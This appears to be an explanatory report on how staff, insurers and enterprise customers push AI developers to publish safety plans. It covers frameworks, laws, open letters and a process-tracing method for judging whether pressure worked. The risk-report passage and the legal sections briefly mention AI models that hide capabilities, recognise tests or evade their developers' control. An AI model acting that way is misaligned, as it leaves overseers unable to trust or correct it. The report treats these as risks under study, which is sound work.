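# How Employees, Insurers and Enterprise Customers Press AI Developers to Publish Safety Plans

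## What AI developers publish about safety and what is missing

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them are working towards superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They publish a fair amount about safety, but nearly all of it deals with models that already exist or soon will. No developer has published a complete account of how it would keep a superintelligent system safe. Governments could require one by law. Otherwise, pressure to publish one has to come from people a developer depends on, such as its staff, insurers and customers.

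### Four kinds of document

The term "safety plan" covers documents with quite different purposes, so a company can truthfully claim to have published one without addressing the hardest question.

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Frameworks typically require specific safeguards once a model has specific capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also has rules on when the company must write risk reports and how outside reviewers examine them, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit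 Future of Life Institute, the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Model reports and risk reports cover particular models, as do the system cards and model cards that developers release with new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 6, which is much weaker, is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

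A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff report wrongdoing or danger, who investigates, and how the company protects the person reporting. Anthropic publishes one, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, alongside its safety framework. Such a policy matters because staff are often the only people who can tell whether a company is following its own framework, though it adds nothing to the technical case for safety.

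A superintelligence plan would be a developer's account of how it will keep a superintelligent system safe, from training to use. The Future of Life Institute has written down what it looks for in one, and the list is demanding:

- a detailed technical agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment (getting the system to pursue the intended aims) and control (containing it if it does not), with a protocol for serious warning signs;
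- clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and a roadmap to security good enough to hold off state-backed attackers before critically dangerous systems exist;
- an explanation of who would govern the system, how the company would stop insiders from using it to seize political power, and how people would share in the benefits if AI replaced them at work.

No published document meets that description. The nearest is probably *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind's safety team released in April 2025. The paper uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that performs at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment, one inside the model and one in the security of the system around it. Deployment decisions would then rest on a "safety case", a structured argument that the model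 either lacks the capability to do serious harm or would be caught trying. The paper has real technical content, but it is a safety team's research agenda rather than a strategy the company's leadership has declared. It also sets aside what the team calls structural risks, and the AGI it addresses is well short of superintelligence.

### Who has published what

For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to a panel of seven outside experts. Five of the nine had a safety framework. The table also gives two of the panel's grades, one for risk assessment (how well a company tests its models and reports the results) and one for existential safety (its preparation for systems that match or exceed people).

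| Company | Safety framework at 3 June 2026 | Whistleblowing policy | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Published | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Published | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Shared with the index, not published | C+ | D |
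| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Not published; some details available | D+ | F |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not published | D- | F |
| Z.ai | None | Not published | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | Not published | F | F |
| DeepSeek | None | Not published | F | F |
| Mistral | None | Not published | F | F |

The four companies without a framework had signed joint industry commitments, but the panel gave these little weight. No company scored above D+ for existential safety in the index's table, although the summary text gives the upper limit as C-. The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and placed them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. None of the nine companies has published a numerical bound on the chance that its alignment or control methods will fail.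 Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy, but has not published it.

The index's grades reflect a point of view. One indicator, in a different domain of the index, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Readers who reject that call may want to discount the grades somewhat, but anyone can check which documents exist and in which version.

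Developers have published more about safety since June, but still no plan for superintelligence. On 8 July Anthropic replaced version 3.3 of its framework with version 3.4. (The index lists version 3.2, but 3.3 had been in force since 26 May.) Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August, after its Astra model came near the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from sandboxed research through internal use to public release. A superintelligence plan would need to cover the same stages, but this document describes how OpenAI manages risk at present. The first of five headings in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". The heading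 states the goal against which the company measures itself each year, but the report covers progress towards that goal and leaves open how the company means to reach it.

### Two documents that come close

In *Built for broad benefit*, an OpenAI essay whose full title includes "our plan", Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out three goals: build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They think that by March 2028 AI systems working with OpenAI's staff may do a significant fraction of its research. They discuss safety mainly in connection with the first goal, arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes. They also call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed.

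One can find this reasoning persuasive without considering it a superintelligence plan. It has no technical method or capability threshold, and it does not specify what would make OpenAI stop. If AI systems are to help solve alignment, a plan would have to be most specific about how to establish that they are trustworthy enough for the job, but the essay does not explain this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had written in April that he expected periods in which OpenAI would work with governments and other developers until they had "sufficiently solved" serious problems before going further. He did not say who would judge whether the problems were sufficiently solved, or by what test.

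Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is the stronger candidate because it contains dated goals and a public log of progress on them. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to automate its investigations of attacks and move towards comprehensive AI-assisted monitoring of its own development work by 1 January 2027, and to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Two policy papers were due in December and January. The log records that one security deadline slipped from May to September. It also records that a goal on red-teaming (attacking one's own safeguards to find holes) was completed early, after an automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

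The roadmap no longer has a goal for alignment. The May version had one, due on 1 October, to check training data systematically against the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave and to run regular alignment assessments. In October Anthropic retired the goal without replacing it. The company explained that it had done much of the work and that the extra check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. This explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, and the retirement is not evidence that alignment work has stopped. But outsiders now have no dated alignment goal to hold the company to, apart from a promise to keep the public version of the document on Claude's behavior current.

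The roadmap also covers only a short period. Its expectations end when AI could automate the work of top research teams, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027 and which is roughly when the problem of superintelligence begins. Its security and monitoring goals for the period before then are useful, and they are more than any other developer's documents in the index offer, but they aren't a plan for superintelligence. The public also sees only a redacted version, while all full-time employees get the full text.

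Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further on policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that governments should adopt, built on risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a managed pace at the frontier. When Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks at the end of November, Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It is hard for outsiders to verify whether a company is satisfied with its own progress.

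### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 is the main law now in force that requires AI developers to publish safety information. Its stricter tier covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff. Each company must publish a framework on its website describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights (the files that make up a trained model). It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish transparency reports on its models. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to a state emergency office instead of publishing them.

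New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 has matching duties on frameworks and transparency reports, and also requires independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the "real levers for accountability" in recent legislation.

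The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act, whose safety requirements start at a threshold of 10^25 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined and must show compliance some other way. Signatories write a framework and a report on each covered model, and send the full versions to the EU's AI Office. The code expects them to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

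None of the four requires a superintelligence plan. The closest they come is in their lists of risks, where SB 53 includes AI systems that evade the control of their developers or users and the EU code includes loss of control. A developer therefore has to address loss of control, but it can do so with tests and thresholds for its current models, without explaining how it would control a system far beyond them. The Future of Life Institute cites this gap as a reason for grading existential strategy, which it calls "a dimension not explicitly addressed in leading governance frameworks".

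That could change if proposals now under discussion are adopted. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in November, describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a federal bill that would recognise self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. The White House accord on "Super Intelligence" of September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed up to internal and external audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

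### Why a company may prefer silence

Legal liability is the obvious reason not to publish a serious safety plan. Such a plan would list the dangers a company foresaw and the safeguards it considered, and a plaintiff could quote that list after an accident. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. Anthropic went public in the same month, so shareholders might also sue over a statement that proves wrong.

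Rivals and attackers also read these documents. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap because the full version would expose intellectual property and reveal too much to hostile actors about its current protections. That is a fair reason to withhold security details, but a weaker one for withholding the criteria by which a company would decide to stop.

Each specific promise a developer publishes is also one it can be penalized for breaking. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The damage to its reputation may be greater. Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, but has since made that promise conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Mistral, which has published no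 framework, got an F but could not be criticized for weakening one.

A simpler explanation is that some companies have not published a safety plan because they do not have one. If so, pressure to publish will lead them either to admit this or to release a document with a confident title and little substance, so those applying the pressure need to specify what the document must contain.

Amodei believes that pressure other than legal requirements works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always become "much more interested" in it. He says there is sometimes a similar effect among customers. The claim needs to be tested against cases, because he gives no example in that passage and has an interest in it being believed.

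People who cannot pass laws can press AI developers in four ways. Employees can threaten a developer's reputation and its ability to hire by speaking out, either together in an open letter or alone by resigning. Staff can use whistleblower channels and protections to report a broken safety commitment to someone with the power to act on it, at less risk to their jobs. Insurers can base the price of cover, or whether they offer it at all, on what a developer shows them about its safety planning. Enterprise customers, the businesses and public bodies that buy AI services under contract, can refuse to sign until the developer discloses what they ask for.

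## How to judge whether pressure caused a publication

People who press a company for a document tend to claim credit when it is published. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies, and notes that more than half of them now answer it. He may be right. But answering a survey is very different from publishing a safety plan, and according to Future of Life Institute records, xAI, which had answered since the first edition, did not answer in 2026. Claims like Tegmark's need checking, and the same procedure works whether the pressure came from staff, an insurer or a customer.

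### Five steps

1. State the demand exactly. Write down who asked which company for which document, and what it had to contain. Nobody can test a demand for "more transparency", because almost any publication would satisfy it. A demand to publish the capability level at which training would stop is specific enough to test.
2. Date the demand and the change. The demand has to come first, and early enough for the company to act on it. A long framework takes time to draft and approve, so a letter sent a week before publication probably explains very little.
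3. List the rival causes. A rival cause is another event that could explain the same change, such as a legal deadline, a scandal, a competitor's release or a promise made to a government.
4. Find the company's own explanation. Announcements, change logs and testimony are the usual places. An admission that someone forced the company's hand is strong evidence, because companies have little reason to invent one. For the same reason, silence proves little. A flattering explanation deserves a discount.
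5. Compare the published text with what was asked, clause by clause. An unusual item or phrase that only the people applying pressure had proposed is a kind of fingerprint. If the central item is missing, the demand was at best partly met, even if it clearly prompted the document.

### Four tests for a single case

Nobody can rerun 2024 without the pressure to see whether a company would have published anyway. Political scientists have the same problem with wars and elections, and one method they use is process tracing, which means searching within a single case for evidence that favours one explanation over another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, adapted from the work of Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

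| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation gains a little | It loses a little | A manager praised the campaign in an interview |
| Hoop | It stays in the running | It is out | The demand came before the company decided to publish |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It loses some ground | A leaked memo says the company published to keep its insurance |
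| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out | A complete record of the decision gives the pressure as the only reason |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its murdered trainer. The dog guarding the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the intruder. This is a straw in the wind because it points towards the trainer without proving anything. The mutton used to drug the stable boy came from the trainer's household, which is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began there.

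Collier warns that the same clue can count as a smoking gun or only a straw in the wind, depending on what the investigator already knows. For example, finding a certain phrase in a new framework is weak evidence to someone who knows that every company in the industry uses it. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, but several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier also endorsed later work showing that more than one rival explanation can be true. This is often the case with AI companies. For example, employees might persuade managers to publish early what a law would have required a year later, in which case both the employees and the law belong in the explanation.

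### Putting numbers on the evidence

The addendum also recommends Bayesian methods, which treat evidence as a matter of degree. The rule is short when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the pressure worked ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that an open letter caused a company to publish a safety plan. The plan contains an item from the letter, and a reader judges this three times as likely if the letter caused the publication as if it did not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%, so even with this good evidence, the claim that the letter caused the publication is still more likely false than true.

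A second piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, but only if it is independent of the first, so two news stories that rely on the same insider count as one piece of evidence.

By the same arithmetic, a missing memo matters much less than a wrong date. Suppose a revealing memo has a 20% chance of surfacing if the letter worked and a 1% chance if it did not. Finding the memo raises the probability that the letter worked from 20% to 83%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to about 17%. Now suppose a true explanation would pass a hoop test, such as a check of the dates, 95% of the time and a false one would pass half the time. Failing that test cuts the probability from 20% to about 2%.

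All these inputs are judgements, so the decimals don't indicate precision. The numbers help two people who disagree about a campaign find out which input they disagree about.

### The verdict scale

Four grades describe how well the evidence supports a pressure's effect. Each applies to a particular demand on particular companies.

- Documented effect: the demand came first, the published text matches it, and at least one piece of smoking-gun evidence, such as a company statement or an internal record, ties the change to the pressure. Other causes may have helped.
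- Possible effect: the explanation passes every hoop test, but a rival cause explains the change about as well. The 43% case belongs here.
- No visible effect: someone made a clear demand and the company had time to respond, but it did nothing, or what it did fails a hoop test.
- Untried: nobody has yet used this pressure to make the demand. Proposals and model contract clauses do not count as use.

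"Untried" means only that there is no evidence either way, not that the pressure failed. The scale also grades only whether a pressure caused a publication. A pressure can have a documented effect on a document that hardly matters, so it's worth recording separately what the company published.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best-documented wave of safety publication. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The demand is unusually easy to state because AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the text. Signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds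 at which risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The dates fit that promise well. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies. By March 2025, a month after the French summit, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The December edition lists the same twelve. A one-off promise would produce this rush before a deadline, followed by nine months with no new companies. Steady pressure from customers or staff would more likely have spread the publications out over time.

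All twelve publishers had signed at Seoul or joined afterwards, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing. Among them were Mistral and Inflection AI, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had called the commitments "a crucial step forward" in the UK government press release. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. There is also a selection problem, since companies that already meant to publish had less to lose by signing. The promise probably led some companies to publish and only set a date for others that already planned to.

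Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain it. Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This account is flattering to Anthropic, but the order of events supports it. Williams and Freund support it too, writing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

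In 2026, the main rival cause is the law. Anthropic updated its separate compliance framework in March, and Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in April. The Future of Life Institute connects these updates to approaching American and European legal deadlines. In its new text, Meta promises protocols for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, and California's SB 53 uses the same phrase in its protections for whistleblowers. Under the fifth step, this shared wording is evidence that the law prompted Meta's update. The law doesn't explain everything, though, because at the start of June OpenAI and xAI were still using frameworks last revised in 2025.

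This leaves little that pressure from insurers or customers could explain. The Seoul text discusses the role of governments, academics, civil society and the public, but not insurers or business customers. Neither Anthropic's account of how frameworks spread nor Williams and Freund's mentions them. If corporate buyers had been insisting on frameworks, IBM, Samsung or Mistral would probably have published one during 2025. For this case, both pressures rate as untried unless someone produces a dated demand from an insurer or customer.

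The influence of staff is harder to judge. Employees wrote these frameworks, and some may have argued for them, or for signing at Seoul, long before managers agreed. In that case, staff pressure would be a cause of the Seoul promise rather than a competing explanation for publication. But private arguments leave no public demand to date or compare with the text, so the case supports no grade for staff. The most promising period to investigate is 2023, when neither the Seoul promise nor a legal duty could explain why a company published. Interviews with people who worked on the first frameworks could resolve much of the uncertainty.

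The contents of the twelve frameworks fell short of the promise, though a campaigner who stopped at the second step would have counted all twelve as successes. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. The Seoul text covers both, but only six frameworks had both, and Cohere's had neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria and gave the best of them, Anthropic's, about a third of the available marks.

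### More documents, weaker promises

Counting a company's safety publications can suggest progress even when the company is promising less. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports.

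The old promise always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, Anthropic's starting point has changed from a high level of protection that it might lower to a lower level that it might raise.

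In the new text, Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to stop would hurt Anthropic most.

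Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also found its capability thresholds hard to apply, because tests often could not show whether a model had passed one. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also note that the change did not lower any existing protections. One of their remaining concerns is that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports.

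Some of that weakening has already happened, though Anthropic's example may not have caused it. The Future of Life Institute panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios notes that the panel includes advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, so its finding is worth checking against the companies' frameworks.

Anyone judging a publication therefore has to compare it with the company's previous version as well as with the demand. Anthropic posts a marked-up comparison beside versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its framework, but not beside version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the pause, so readers have to compare that version with the previous one themselves.

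## Organising an open letter by employees

An open letter is a public request signed by many people. An employee gives up less by signing one than by resigning, and a company finds the letter harder to ignore than one person's complaint because it would struggle to replace all the signers. Staff at AI companies have published several since 2024, asking for the right to criticise their employers, limits on military work and government help with slowing AI development. None of the best-known letters asked a developer to publish a superintelligence plan, so for now they are mostly useful as a guide to writing one that does.

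### Whom to address

A letter should go to someone who can grant what it asks. For a safety plan, that usually means a company's leaders, and it can make sense to write to several companies at once. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, Google and OpenAI employees published *We Will Not Be Divided*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that they called on the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They believed the Pentagon was making each company afraid the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Developers give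 a similar reason for not making costly safety promises alone, and a letter to all of them makes that excuse harder to use.

Other employees have addressed their letter to a single executive. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. A sympathetic executive can argue for a request internally but may lack the authority to grant it. In April more than 560 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work. The signatories included directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

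Employees can also appeal to public officials. *Not For Private Gain*, a 2025 letter whose signers included former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit. The two officials allowed the company to restructure after obtaining 20 concessions, according to the organisers' update, Not For Private Gain (2026). The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the new corporation's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, with the first due soon after late October 2026.

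The organisers still regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. In September they found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. A duty owed to an attorney general is also harder to drop than a promise made to staff. The letter may have contributed to this, but it is unclear how much, because the attorneys general were dealing with the restructuring anyway. Only records from their offices could tie a particular concession to the letter.

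*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest of these letters, was addressed to the US government, which can bind every developer at once but doesn't depend on their employees as the companies do. A commenter on *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, raised this objection. The commenter argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials often don't know which issues matter, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act. Both could be right, but employees can use the threat of leaving only when they write to their managers.

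### What to ask for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, had only 13 signers, 11 of whom were current or former OpenAI employees. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the companies concerned. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. TIME quotes their unpaid lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, as calling employees "an important line of safety defense".

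| Demand | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested pay for making it | OpenAI had already begun to drop such terms from its exit agreements in May 2024 | No visible effect at OpenAI, because the change came first |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but no independent body | Possible effect, with the law as a strong rival cause |
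| A culture of open criticism | Hundreds of current staff signed a public statement by name in 2026, though with their managers' support | Too vague to grade |
| No retaliation against staff who go public after other channels fail | No frontier developer appears to have promised this; SB 53 protects reports to managers and authorities, not to the public | No visible effect |

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter appeared, as VentureBeat noted at the time, so the letter cannot have prompted the announcement, though the same worries may have led to both.

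The letters about military work had the advantage of clear demands. The Google staff who wrote to Pichai wanted the company to refuse all classified workloads, because harmful uses could otherwise happen without employees knowing. Anyone can check whether Google's public contracts meet that demand. Press reports at the time described a deal as close, so whether the letter succeeded depends on what Google decided afterwards.

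A demand to keep refusing, as in *We Will Not Be Divided*, is harder to assess because a company that goes on refusing looks the same whether or not its staff influenced it. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, but that doesn't show that the company gave way on surveillance or autonomous killing. Neither letter included a demand for a document, so neither shows whether an open letter can get a company to publish one.

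A few letters have asked for disclosure. A staff letter from February urged the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to give workers "transparency about contracts" with immigration and homeland security agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In late 2025 Amazon employees asked the company for a public plan, though for its AI's energy use rather than for safety. Their request is a useful model because outsiders can see whether a company has published a plan.

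The organisers of Not For Private Gain have come closest to requesting a superintelligence plan. They want OpenAI's yearly report, which it already has to publish, to explain how it would carry out an old promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. That explanation would be one part of a plan for superintelligence.

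Employees who wanted the whole plan could ask a specific company to publish, by a set date, the capability level at which it would halt training, the evidence it would need before resuming, and who would make the decision. They could also ask the company to say publicly if it has no plan. Such specific requests would make it harder for the company to respond with a long document that answers none of them.

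### Names, anonymity and verification

Named signatures carry more weight, but they let employers identify the signers. All four current OpenAI employees who signed *Right to Warn* did so anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the newer letter's list from launch day, recorded 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, so fewer than a quarter withheld their names. The newer letter's wording was milder and several of the signers' own bosses had signed it, which must have made signing safer.

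Both letters printed the employer beside each anonymous entry, so readers can count signers by company, but they have to trust the organisers that the anonymous signers exist. Fake signatures are a danger for any large letter because opponents need only one or two to discredit the rest. Organisers commonly email each signer a confirmation link, and some ask people who have already signed to vouch for others.

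A company email address proves employment but leaves a record on the employer's mail system. Anonymous signers are safer using a personal address and having a colleague whom the organisers already know confirm their employment by phone. As few people as possible should see the real names, and the organisers should agree in advance when to delete them. Signers can also use pseudonyms. An OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his real name, and that the organisers thought the pseudonym would look better.

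Gathering signatures before going public also helps, because the first few signers of a visible list take the greatest risk. *We Will Not Be Divided* gained signatures while it was public. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and the total later came close to 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on its first day. Organisers of a riskier letter could also promise to publish nothing until an agreed number have signed.

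### Many signatures or strong wording

*Pacing the Frontier* is the clearest case of a letter written to attract as many signatures as possible. It is only a few sentences long and opens with the view that AI could greatly improve the future but that this is not guaranteed. It then says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The letter adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone together don't exist yet. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of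 automated AI development".

The signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down or to publish a plan.

The letter appeared on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the count at launch. Mowshowitz had 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison had 1,324 by 2 August. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, xAI. He also quotes a count by Andrew Trask that compares signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

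| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn headcounts depend on who keeps a profile up to date and Trask counted signers by searching the web page for company names. The letter also lists most of Google's signers simply as "Google", and at least one works in its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share may be lower. These errors are too small to explain the difference between Anthropic and the other two. About 96% of the staff in the table had not signed, but many may never have been asked. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

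Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that calling a good outcome "not guaranteed" hides a dispute among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. He thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity, and that security measures and oversight would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He was nonetheless glad the statement existed.

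Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, including that the opening was the softest part, and he preferred Soares's version of the central clause. But he thought that many people would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop", and that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and correct. It allowed people to sign if they agreed on the need to prepare but not on how bad things were. He read the reference to existing government monitoring as a pitch to the White House, rather than as an attempt to look in control, as Soares did. He defended security measures and oversight as necessary even if they would not be enough.

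Nobody tested the stronger version of the letter, so we don't know how many signatures it would have lost, but the signers' personal comments suggest it would have lost some. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries "must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

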